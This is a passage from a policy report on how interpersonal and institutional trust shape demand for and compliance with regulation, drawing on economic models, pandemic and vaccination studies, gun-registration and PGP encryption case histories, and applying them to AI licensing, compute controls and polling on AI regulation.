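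Distrust of civil servants and of major companies gave similar results. Distrust was less strongly linked to strict employment law. Interpersonal distrust explained only 11% of the variation in how strict that law was, and Finland, Norway and Sweden combined high trust with rigid employment rules.

People in distrustful countries also want more government control. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in Nordic and English-speaking countries. Distrust of officials seems to do little to reduce this demand, though there is less support for concluding that it greatly increases it. In post-communist countries surveyed in 2006, people who distrusted the government were only about 3 percentage points more likely than others to prefer a planned economy. In a wider group of countries,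 distrust of civil servants had no clear link with wanting the government to take more responsibility for people's welfare.

### How a country gets stuck

Aghion and colleagues use a model to explain why people would want more power for officials they think are corrupt. In the model, people choose how to behave and then vote on the rules. A share α of the population is civic and the rest is uncivic. Anyone can start a business, which produces between 0 and 1 unit of output depending on the owner's talent, or 1/2 on average. A civic owner produces a tiny extra amount, ε. An uncivic owner also does harm e to everyone else, for instance by polluting. In the model, e is greater than 1, so the harm always exceeds what the business produces.

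Without regulation everyone starts a business, and society's net gain is

A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

If people vote for regulation instead, each business needs an official's permission. Officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell a civic applicant from an uncivic one. Civic officials therefore turn everyone away, while uncivic officials admit anyone who pays a bribe. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, since a higher one drives away too many applicants. Civic applicants refuse to pay, and uncivic applicants pay only if their business will produce more than 1/2.

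A business therefore opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and then only if the applicant is in the more productive half. Those businesses produce 3/4 on average and each does harm e, so the net gain is

R = ((1 − α)²/2)(3/4 − e)

Suppose that e is 1.5 and ε is close to zero.

| Civic share of the population | Net gain without regulation (A) | Net gain with regulation (R) | Better choice |
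|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 | Regulate |
| 40% | −0.40 | −0.14 | Regulate |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.06 | Regulate |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 | Leave business free |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | Leave business free |

A and R are equal when α, the share of people who are civic, is about 0.63, so society regulates whenever the share is lower than that. With no civic people, every official takes bribes, but regulation still helps because the cost of the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. A ban that nobody could bribe their way around would be better still, with a net gain of 0 instead of −0.38. This is why people in the model want stricter control even though they know officials are corrupt.

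Regulation in turn affects whether civic or uncivic people do better. Without regulation, civic people do better by the small amount ε. With regulation, uncivic people gain an extra (3/8)(1 − α), partly from bribes they collect as officials and partly from businesses they could open only by paying a bribe. When 40% of people are civic (α = 0.4), this advantage is 0.225, nearly half of what an average business produces.

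The model therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, everybody is civic and nobody wants regulation. In the other, nobody is civic, regulation is heavy and bribery is universal. Suppose 40% of a country's people are civic, and four fifths of children take after their parents while the rest choose for themselves. The children who choose for themselves all become uncivic because they are better off that way, so the civic share falls to 32% in the next generation and about 26% in the one after.

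These results depend on some strong assumptions, such as that voters cannot choose to fine a business after it has done harm. If officials could recognise careful applicants and let them in, people would gain more from being civic and the trap should weaken.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the link between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries. Some of the main exceptions are post-communist countries with high distrust and few rules, which they argue had not yet settled into either outcome. That may be true, but it also conveniently explains away the exceptions. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but do not claim to have proved it.

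The end of communism allowed a partial test, because governments gave up near-total control of business in countries where trust was already low. The model predicts that corruption would then rise and trust would fall. In 2006, 81% of households in these countries thought that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more there than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But distrust of other people, the central variable in the model, rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. This difference was clearer among the young.

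### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

In *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, Pitlik and Kouba (2014) object that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials as well as businesses, which ought to make them wary of regulation. They also point out that Aghion and colleagues tested the claim about corrupt governments only indirectly. In Pitlik and Kouba's own data on more than 100,000 people in 37 OECD and EU countries, the effect of interpersonal trust on support for government intervention depended on people's confidence in officials and in companies.

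Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, analysed each country's surveys separately and then combined the results. Low confidence in companies increased the demand for regulation, while confidence in the government made no difference. If people were weighing the faults of business against the faults of government, both kinds of confidence should have mattered. Czeglédi suggests that most people judge companies by their intentions and ask for regulation without considering how well the government would carry it out.

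This could explain why so many people want governments they distrust to regulate AI. It also suggests that a scandal at an AI company would raise demand for rules more than a scandal at the regulator would lower it. Neither study measured whether people who wanted a rule obeyed it.

### Infections in 177 countries

The pandemic was closer to a test of obedience, because governments around the world asked people to do similar things at about the same time. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted the rates for conditions that governments cannot quickly change, such as climate, altitude and income, and then compared them with 28 factors that might explain the differences.

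Countries with more trust had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of infections worldwide (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and doing the same for interpersonal trust would have prevented 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Official ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infections.

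Trust also had no link with the share of infected people who died. That makes sense if trust affects how people behave before they catch the virus. It fits less well with Bollyky and colleagues' suggestion that trust worked partly through vaccination, since vaccines also make infections less deadly. However, few people had access to vaccines for much of the period.

Infection rates are an indirect measure of obedience. The study's most direct measure was smartphone data on how much people reduced their movements. Countries with less corrupt governments had larger reductions, but the study reports no such link for either kind of trust. Even this measure is rough, because people also stay at home out of fear, and many can do so only if their job allows it.

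The figure of 40.3% probably overstates what trust alone could do. Bollyky and colleagues tested each explanation separately, and countries with low interpersonal trust also tended to have corrupt governments and unequal incomes. They describe the study as an "ecological analysis", which compares whole populations and cannot show why individuals behave as they do. Suppose that 70% of people trust the government in one country and 30% in another, and that 80% obey a rule in the first and 50% in the second. Trust might explain the difference, but the figures would be the same if trusting and distrustful people obeyed equally often within each country and the first country had better inspectors.

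### Mixed results from other pandemic studies

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared deaths in 35 mostly rich countries and found fewer where people trusted the government and each other. Casey estimated that a country where 10 percentage points more people trusted the government had about 227 fewer deaths per million by September 2021. However, the results depended on which measure of trust Casey used. The model also predicted far too many deaths in Australia, Iceland, Japan and New Zealand, which are islands, and in South Korea, whose only land border is with North Korea. These countries could probably close their borders more easily, whatever their citizens thought of the government.

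Two larger comparisons found no benefit from trust in other people. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* covers 213 countries and reports no association between adjusted infection rates and social capital, a broader concept that includes trust between people. Casey also describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in other people was associated with worse outcomes, perhaps because people took fewer precautions around people they trusted.

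Trust in authorities can have a similar drawback. *Risk-driven or authority-based?*, a study of compliance in China, reports that seeing a risk was less strongly linked to following the rules among people with more trust in the government and experts. People who believe the authorities have a danger under control may feel less need to protect themselves.

Governments in high-trust countries may also impose weaker rules. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, describes the view that some governments acted later or less strictly because they relied on citizens to behave responsibly. Aghion and colleagues similarly found that trusting countries had fewer business regulations. Infection rates therefore reflect both how strict the rules were and how well people obeyed them. *In trust we trust* (Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) found that strict policies were central to limiting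 excess deaths.

Studies of individuals suggest that compliance depends on which authority people trust. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* draws on a survey of 3,369 people in twelve countries and territories. People with more trust in public health institutions reported wearing masks and keeping their distance more often, while trust in national political leaders predicted neither. *In science we (should) trust* describes an experiment in which people in nine countries said how likely they were to comply in imagined situations. When the situation implied that others were complying and expected everyone to comply, people with high trust in science were more likely to say they would, but trust in government made no significant difference. These findings are mildly encouraging for a technical AI agency, because people who dislike the president might still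 follow the agency's advice.

Comparing states within one country removes some of the differences between nations. Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, found that American states with interpersonal trust one standard deviation above average had COVID-19 death rates about 13% lower, after adjusting for age and other illnesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in poverty was associated with 23% more deaths. The study tested these factors one at a time, so the trust figure may partly reflect poverty.

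### Vaccination in 114 countries

Vaccination measures cooperation better than infection does because getting vaccinated is something a person does. Leblang, Smith and Wesselbaum (2024), in *Trust in institutions affects vaccination campaign outcomes*, compared the share of people in 114 countries who were fully vaccinated against COVID-19 by August 2022. They measured institutional trust with surveys from 2009 to 2017, so the pandemic could not have influenced the answers. Their index combined confidence in the national government, the courts, the military, financial institutions and the honesty of elections.

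Countries with higher trust had higher vaccination rates. The estimates imply that a country at the average rate of 53% would have a rate of about 60% if its trust were one standard deviation higher, or about 57% after controls for vaccine supply, perceived corruption, inequality and other conditions.

The effect of trust on vaccination was largest in the 21 low-income countries and smaller in the 57 middle-income ones. In the 36 high-income countries it was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to suggest that trust mattered less there than in the sample as a whole. Bollyky and colleagues had found that higher trust was associated with higher vaccination rates, but they grouped upper-middle-income and high-income countries together, used an earlier date and did not control for other differences. Certificates and job mandates may also have led many distrustful people in high-income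 countries to get vaccinated by 2022. However, Leblang and colleagues found no significant effect of mandates on vaccination rates in the global sample.

To test whether trust was the cause, the researchers used only the differences in trust that they could predict from each country's past influenza cases, reasoning that outbreaks reduce trust in institutions. The result barely changed, but the test is not very convincing. Past influenza predicted trust only weakly, with a test statistic of 7.2, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Countries with good health systems also record more influenza cases, and good health systems could raise vaccination directly.

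Leblang and colleagues report that trust also made vaccination campaigns faster. They lacked detailed data on when people were vaccinated, so they measured how quickly each country received vaccines. Faster deliveries may reflect a government's purchasing more than its citizens' willingness to be vaccinated.

### Taxes and hidden business

The shadow economy is a more lasting form of disobedience, and Kogler and colleagues found that it tends to be smaller where trust is higher. Critics of regulation often point out that countries with more rules also have larger shadow economies, and conclude that the rules lead firms to hide their business.

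Pinotti (2012) argues instead, in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, that where people do not trust each other, businesses behave worse and voters demand more rules, so heavy regulation and off-the-books business appear together without one causing the other. When Pinotti controlled for interpersonal trust, countries with more regulation no longer had worse outcomes. A further test using differences in population size gave the same result.

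If that is right, abolishing rules in a low-trust country would not by itself bring hidden businesses into the open. But the analysis doesn't show that distrust makes an individual firm hide its income. In an earlier version of his paper, Pinotti attributes much of the apparent harm from regulation to differences in culture that other studies had left out. Interpersonal trust is one sign of that culture, and surveys of it may also reflect how honest people and officials are.

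Across countries, interpersonal distrust is only weakly correlated with acceptance of cheating. The World Values Survey asks whether it can be justified to claim government benefits to which one has no right. In the countries studied by Aghion and colleagues, acceptance of such claims had a correlation of 0.258 with interpersonal distrust, so distrust accounts for about 7% of the variation. This suggests that many people expect strangers to cheat but still disapprove of it.

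Trust also seems to help governments collect high taxes. Pitlik and Kouba describe research by Andreas Bergh, Christian Bjørnskov and Gert Svendsen, who argue that trusting societies can afford generous welfare states because fewer people cheat on taxes and benefits and officials need less supervision. Pitlik and Kouba also cite a study of 29 European countries in which people who saw their government as efficient and fair were more in favour of higher taxes and public spending. High trust therefore does not always go with less government, since it seems to go with fewer permits but more taxes.

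### Separating distrust from corruption and weak administration

Corruption and a shortage of inspectors can reduce compliance even if nobody's sense of duty changes. Take the inequality c ≤ pF + L + k·s again, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, a felt duty L of 40 and no influence from other people's behaviour. If the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected penalty is 30 and 70% of people comply.

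Now suppose that half of the inspectors accept a bribe of 20 instead of reporting the offence. An offender's expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 18, and compliance falls to 58%. If the government then lays off enough inspectors to halve the chance of detection, the expected loss is 9 and compliance falls to 49%. People who know about the bribes will probably tell a pollster they distrust officials. A comparison with an honest, well-staffed country would show low trust alongside low compliance, although distrust had not caused anyone to disobey.

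Weak administration can also prevent willing people from complying. In the data used by Leblang and colleagues, Yemen had fully vaccinated only 1.5% of its population, while Chile had vaccinated 92.2%. Vaccine supply strongly predicted vaccination across the sample, since people could not be vaccinated where doses had not arrived. Similarly, a firm may want to register with the authorities but find that the office has no working system for registration.

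Leblang and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that trust is more than a sign of honest government. In their data, trust and perceived corruption correlated at −0.57, so the two overlap only partly. When they added perceived corruption and several other conditions to the analysis, the estimated effect of trust hardly changed, and perceived corruption had no significant effect. But both measures came from the same opinion surveys. People's impression of corruption is a poor guide to how often inspectors take bribes, and the analysis had no general measure of administrative competence.

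The natural experiments on medical betrayals are better evidence than the country comparisons that distrust itself reduces cooperation, because families on both sides of Cameroon's old colonial border, for instance, now live under the same national government. The country comparisons show that low trust and low compliance often occur together on a large scale, but not how much of the gap in compliance would close if only trust improved.

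The right remedy depends on which cause is largest. A government whose inspectors take bribes needs audits and prosecutions, and one with too few inspectors needs to hire more. A campaign to build trust would do little to fix either problem, and could mislead people if the inspectors are corrupt.

### AI rules in a low-trust country

Together, these studies predict that a low-trust country will write strict AI rules, enforce them weakly and sometimes corruptly, and respond to failures by demanding stricter ones.

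The prediction that distrustful people will want strict rules has the best support. Several analyses link this demand to distrust of companies or of other people, and distrust of the government does little to reduce it. The link between distrust and strict laws is also fairly solid outside poor countries, though the data concern business permits and employment law from around 2000, and safety rules for a new technology could follow a different pattern. It is reasonable to expect weak enforcement because distrust, corruption and hidden business often occur together. The idea that distrustful people would disobey even if officials were honest and competent has much less support, and vaccination data from high-income countries such as the United States suggest the opposite.

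Licensing AI systems is the safety rule most like the permits in the model. An official who cannot tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one faces the same problem as the official in the model who cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. The official might refuse everyone, approve everyone whose paperwork is complete, or favour companies that offer something in return. A large developer is more likely to offer a future job or promise a data centre than to offer cash. Unlike additional forms, reliable safety tests with published results would make such favours harder to hide and would reward careful developers.

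Compute controls depend on officials in several countries, because chips may pass through several ports and resellers before they reach a data centre. A smuggler needs only one place where customs officers take bribes or never inspect cargo. The level of trust in the country that wrote the rule may therefore matter less than the honesty and staffing of the weakest customs office along the route.

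Interpersonal trust is probably most relevant to provenance rules, since people who expect everyone else to post unlabelled AI images have little reason to label their own. The studies of infection suggest that interpersonal trust may matter more than trust in government, but their findings on its effect conflict. A platform that labels images automatically would avoid much of this problem, because labelling would not depend on whether users trust each other.

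## Case histories of organised refusal to comply

Unlike people who hide cash income, some people break a rule openly, urge everyone else to do the same, and sometimes win. This happened in two American disputes, one over registering rifles and the other over exporting encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them.

### Rifle registration in three states

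In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The next year New York and Connecticut expanded their bans on the sale of "assault weapons", a legal category that is mostly semi-automatic rifles with military-style features such as a pistol grip. The AR-15 is the best known of these rifles. Illinois passed a similar ban in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park.

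All three states let people keep most of the guns they already owned if they registered them by a deadline. Registering required owners to give up only information, and failing to register was a crime. Most owners still seem not to have registered, though no state knows how many were required to.

| State and deadline | Registered | Estimate of what owners should have registered | Implied compliance |
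|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, end of 2013 | About 50,000 guns | 115,000 to 372,000 guns | 13% to 43% |
| New York, April 2014 | 44,485 guns | Up to 1 million guns | 4% or more |
| Illinois, start of 2024 | Guns or accessories from about 29,000 owners | Guns from about 480,000 owners | About 6% |

The New York figures come from records that the state released only after a lawsuit. The Trace (2015), a news outlet that covers gun violence, took the estimate of one million from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association. The association based it on sales data and federal background checks, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Yorkers Defy Cuomo’s SAFE Act*. The association believes that registration laws cannot work, and a high estimate makes them look worse. The Trace gives the million as a number of owners, while Smith (2016), in *Massive noncompliance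 with SAFE Act*, gives it as a number of guns. Even so, New Yorkers would have registered half of their guns only if the estimate were more than ten times too high.

*Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) explains how the industry produced its high and low estimates for Connecticut. The high estimate uses national sales and manufacturing figures, which implied that the state had 372,000 rifles with high-capacity magazines in 2011. The low estimate starts from 460,000 background checks on Connecticut rifle buyers over 15 years. About a quarter of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which gives 115,000. That figure could be too low, because private sales did not require a check. It could also be too high, because some owners had sold their guns or moved them out of state before the registration deadline.

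The Illinois estimate is even cruder. WBEZ (2024), a Chicago public radio station, cites a national poll in which 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15. If the same share of the state's 2.4 million firearm licence holders had one, that would be 480,000 people. The national share may be too high for Illinois, because nearly a third of its licence holders live in Cook County, which had banned many of these guns since 2013. A gun dealers' group quoted by Lincoln Daily News put compliance at 4% to 8%.

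### Why owners did not register

Many owners believe that the Second Amendment right to bear arms covers these rifles. Some also saw registration as a first step towards confiscation, as GBH (2015) reported from New York. The law they were refusing to obey let them keep their guns, so their distrust concerned what a later government might do with the list. Supporters of the laws thought the rifles were dangerous enough to justify registration. Mike Lawlor, a senior Connecticut official, told Connecticut Public (2014) that these guns are designed to kill many people quickly. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois said that the authorities should know who owns a gun if someone uses it in a crime.

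Administrative problems probably caused some of the failure. Illinois opened its registration website only three months before the deadline and adopted its final rules two weeks after it. A gun seller told WBEZ (2024) that some owners did not know the law covered certain pistols and shotguns. More than 6,000 people registered late, in January 2024, although it meant admitting they had missed the deadline.

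Others refused publicly. Protesters in New York shredded their registration forms, and Darren Bailey, a former Illinois legislator, posted a video of himself shooting at a target that read "I will NOT comply". Most owners who failed to register did nothing so public. Some moved their guns to another state, which is evasion. One Illinois dealer suggested something closer to creative compliance: fitting a rifle with a manual bolt, which would make it legal, and swapping the part back if the courts overturned the ban.

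The public refusals may have mattered mainly because quieter owners learned from them what to expect of each other. Joseph Fuller, a New Yorker who had not registered, told GBH that friends had advised him not to bother. Contingent consent worked against the government here because the people whose example mattered were fellow gun owners, who were not registering.

### Sheriffs who declined to enforce

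Local officials made refusal safer. *New York's Gun Control Law Gets Even More Controversial* (Mann, 2013) reports that 52 of the state's 62 counties passed resolutions against the law and that half a dozen sheriffs announced they would not enforce it. More than 80 Illinois sheriffs later did the same. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) counted over 200 counties in nine states that had vowed not to enforce new gun restrictions.

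The sheriffs said they were upholding the Constitution. They also answer to local voters, many of whom own these guns. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York replied that it would be dangerous for every official to choose which laws to enforce. Some sheriffs were torn. Dave Favro of Clinton County, New York, hated the law and hoped to enforce it as little as possible, but decided he could not order his deputies to ignore it.

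By mid-2016, New York police had made 11 arrests for failing to register an otherwise legal assault weapon. They made far more under other parts of the law, and PolitiFact counted 11,893 arrests in total by February 2017, about four fifths of them in New York City. One upstate sheriff said the numbers were low in rural counties because people there obeyed the law. That may be true of illegal sales, which the sheriff mentioned, but it is hard to reconcile with the registration figures.

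Enforcement also faced obstacles other than sympathetic sheriffs. The Cook County sheriff's office fully supported the Illinois law, but said it could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime, and that warrants for such searches were very hard to get. Non-registration was also widespread in Connecticut, which has no county sheriffs, and Lawlor said the state would not look for offenders.

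Making a breach visible would not have been enough by itself. In Massachusetts, dealers and buyers themselves told the state about prohibited rifle sales, according to research described by the Rady School of Management (2022). The sales continued because nobody acted on the reports.

The refusal largely defeated registration, but the bans on sales survived. A federal appeals court upheld the Illinois law by two votes to one in July 2026 (Meisel, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Illinois’ ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*). The dissenting judge argued that the Constitution protects the AR-15 because so many Americans have chosen it. If that view prevails, widespread ownership will have given opponents a legal argument as well as a lower individual risk of punishment. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to similar bans and seemed closely divided (CBS News, *Supreme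 Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*).

### Encryption and the spread of PGP

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that foreign enemies and criminals would use it to hide their messages. The FBI wanted to outlaw encryption that investigators could not bypass. In 1993 the government proposed Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but allow the government to decrypt them.

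Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in June 1991. He explains the timing in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement written for a court case. The Senate was considering a resolution that, had it become binding law, would have made manufacturers build "trap doors" for the government into their products. Zimmermann wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and he gave PGP away so it would spread as widely as possible.

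Users copied PGP around the world, and it became the usual way to encrypt email. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the export rules, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The investigation made the program more popular. It is unclear whether Zimmermann had broken the rules. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, told the Los Angeles Times (*Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*) that Zimmermann had never exported it. Zimmermann has since told the Internet Hall of Fame that he was "quite guilty", because he had worked on the second version with programmers overseas.

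Zimmermann also exposed a weakness in the rule. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a printed book, which anyone abroad could scan and turn back into a working program. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book available in libraries. The publisher asked the State Department whether the rules covered the book but got no answer, and Zimmermann heard that the agencies involved could not agree. Yet when another programmer, Philip Karn, asked to export similar code on a floppy disk, the government classed the disk as a defence article.

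### Code as speech

Opponents argued that if printed code was speech, the same code on a disk was too, and the government could not require a licence to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued on those grounds. A federal judge in California agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

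Other judges disagreed about how much this mattered. A judge in Washington rejected Karn's challenge in 1996. In April 2000, after the rules had changed, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left open whether the government's security interests could justify restrictions. The lawsuits put pressure on the government but never settled the question.

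### Why the government gave way

The government retreated in stages. It first eased the export rules for banks and for products that let investigators recover a key, then for moderately strong encryption in general (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*). In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

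Commercial pressure probably explains the loosening of US encryption export controls better than PGP alone. Foreign firms already sold comparable products under looser rules, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, so the controls reduced American companies' sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. The companies mostly obeyed the rules, often by selling weaker versions abroad, while they lobbied to change them. Privacy groups joined the lobbying, and by 1999 five congressional committees had worked on a bill to loosen the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. PGP contributed by making it obvious that strong encryption had already spread abroad.

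*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw the new rules as a victory. The government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*).

Like the gun owners, Zimmermann worried about future governments. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes his 1996 Senate testimony, in which he argued that voters sometimes elect very bad people, and that a government able to watch all its opponents might be the last one elected. Competent and honest officials can do little to answer this objection, because they will eventually leave. Limits that are hard for a successor to undo, such as never creating the list or the trap door, address it better.

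A government can reverse a breach of a gun law by seizing the rifle, but it cannot recall a program once thousands of people have copied it. Open-weight models resemble PGP in this respect, although running the largest ones requires far more expensive hardware. The argument about speech fits them less well, because programmers can read source code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little to people. A court might treat weights more like a machine part than a book.

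### When resistance fades

In both cases, many people could break the rule with little chance of detection. They had an argument about rights and belonged to a group that admired refusal. Gun owners also had support from officials. Other rules met loud opposition and still became routine, and comparing them with these two cases suggests which conditions matter most.

| | Rifle registration | PGP | Seat belts | Indoor smoking bans |
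|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Hundreds of thousands | Few, then many | Nearly everyone in a car | Smokers and venue owners |
| Breach easy to see? | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Shared identity | Strong | Strong among programmers and privacy advocates | Weak | Weak |
| Sympathetic officials | Many sheriffs | Some in Congress | Some legislators | Some local politicians |
| Rights argument | Bearing arms | Speech and privacy | Personal freedom | Personal freedom and property |
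| Result | Most did not register | Government relaxed the rule | Most people comply | Most people comply |

New York passed the first American law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, when only about one American in seven wore one. Opponents said the government should not protect people from themselves. In Massachusetts they persuaded voters to repeal the state's law in 1986, and the legislature restored it in 1994. Today about nine in ten Americans in the front seat wear a belt, though New Hampshire still does not require adults to wear one.

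A police officer can see an unfastened seat belt from the roadside. Fastening it takes two seconds and soon becomes a habit. People who disliked seat belts had no clubs, magazines or traditions built around not wearing them. Indoor smoking bans had the further advantage of making bar and restaurant owners responsible, so a smoker had to defy the person serving the drinks, who could be fined for allowing it.

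A rights argument and a large number of opponents are evidently not enough. Sympathetic officials seem helpful but not essential, since PGP spread while federal agents were investigating its author. A low chance of punishment looks more important, whether because nobody can see the breach or because nobody will act on it. Identity then gives people a reason to refuse and to encourage each other. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on four cases whose outcomes were already known. The seat-belt case also differs in what people feared. Wearing a belt is a small nuisance that never gets worse, while a gun owner who registers may worry about what comes next for as long as the list exists.

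### Organised opposition to AI rules

Opponents of AI regulation have begun to appeal to rights. In 2025 Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in the United States. *Right to compute* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) covers government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. If such restrictions infringe the rights to property and free expression, they must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights.

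The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* acknowledges that some technology leaders see high risks in powerful computing, but objects to far-reaching restrictions that other governments have proposed. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation". The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov sits. Legislators in New Hampshire introduced a similar bill. Critics worry that such laws would make it harder to act quickly against a dangerous system, because the government would first have to prove its case in court.

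The Montana law cannot block federal chip controls or a federal licence, because federal law takes precedence, and a later state legislature could override it. For now it mostly constrains state agencies and local governments. It may matter more as an early sign of official sympathy for developers who resist AI rules. Gun owners had the support of sheriffs who would not enforce a law after it passed, whereas a developer in Montana could point out that the state had declared its suspicion of AI rules before they passed.

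Companies and investors have put more money into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in 2025, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours one national framework over separate state laws, which its backers say would slow American companies and help China. A rival network, Public First, received $20 million from the AI developer Anthropic and supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its supporters argue that the industry should not be able to use its money to avoid regulation.

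The AI industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and groups favouring safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news outlet Transformer. Transformer also judged that the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are only weak evidence of what voters think about regulation.

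Advocates of open models come closest to the PGP tradition. They argue that published weights let independent researchers check a model, let people use it without sending their data to a company, and keep a few firms from controlling the technology. Their opponents reply that users can remove the safeguards and that a release can't be undone. Many open-model advocates joined large technology companies in campaigning against a safety bill for large models, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Like the software companies that had opposed the encryption rules, they lobbied and did not have to disobey any rule.

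Local campaigners against data centres mostly want more regulation, so a politician would be wrong to count them as opponents of AI rules, even though their campaigns can look like part of the same resistance. Residents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise, and many ask for tighter planning rules or a pause in construction.

### Where mass refusal is most likely

Licensing of frontier developers lacks most of the conditions for mass refusal. There are only a handful of companies, so none could refuse unnoticed. They are more likely to act like the software companies of the 1990s, which obeyed the rules and lobbied to change them. However, a single person could be enough to defeat licensing by posting an unlicensed open-weight model in protest. PGP spread in a similar way, after one person released it and many others copied it, whereas gun registration failed only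 when thousands of people refused to comply.

Compute controls would start to resemble rifle registration if a government required people to register powerful graphics cards at home. Millions of people own these cards, police could not see them without a search, gamers and programmers have strong communities, and the right-to-compute movement would supply the argument about rights. A threshold high enough to exclude home computers would avoid a fight the government might well lose, but it would miss anyone who linked many small machines together.

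A duty on ordinary users to label AI-made content would affect even more people, but those who post unlabelled pictures have little in common and no obvious shared cause, so they are more likely to quietly neglect the duty than to organise against it. Putting the duty on platforms and AI services would follow the example of the smoking bans, which gave bar owners a reason to stop customers from smoking.

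## Surveys of whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Voters and employees can help or hinder an AI regulator, even though most people will never have to obey a chip control or apply for a licence to train an AI model. Polls from 2025 and 2026 roughly measure how much public goodwill the regulator would start with.

### Demand for rules

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) all wanted more regulation.

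Other polls from that autumn had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer thought so of competing with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

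Demand for AI rules is broad, but most people do not consider them urgent. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, but far below the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living. Many people who want AI rules would probably not change their vote to get them.

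### Confidence in those who would write the rules

From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Majorities doubted each. The Next Web gives the sample as 5,119 adults, from a panel that Pew recruits by picking home addresses at random.

The best-known international figures on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers from 23,216 adults in March and April 2025, a year before the report came out. The United States came last of 30 countries at 31%, just behind Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Britain was at 39%, the average was 54%, and Singapore came first at 81%.

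In a Pew survey that same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, according to Stanford HAI. That is 13 points more trust than Ipsos found with a similar question. People may find it easier to believe that a government will be effective than that it will be responsible, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Either way, a change of a few points between polls by different organizations means very little.

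### An experiment on competing designs

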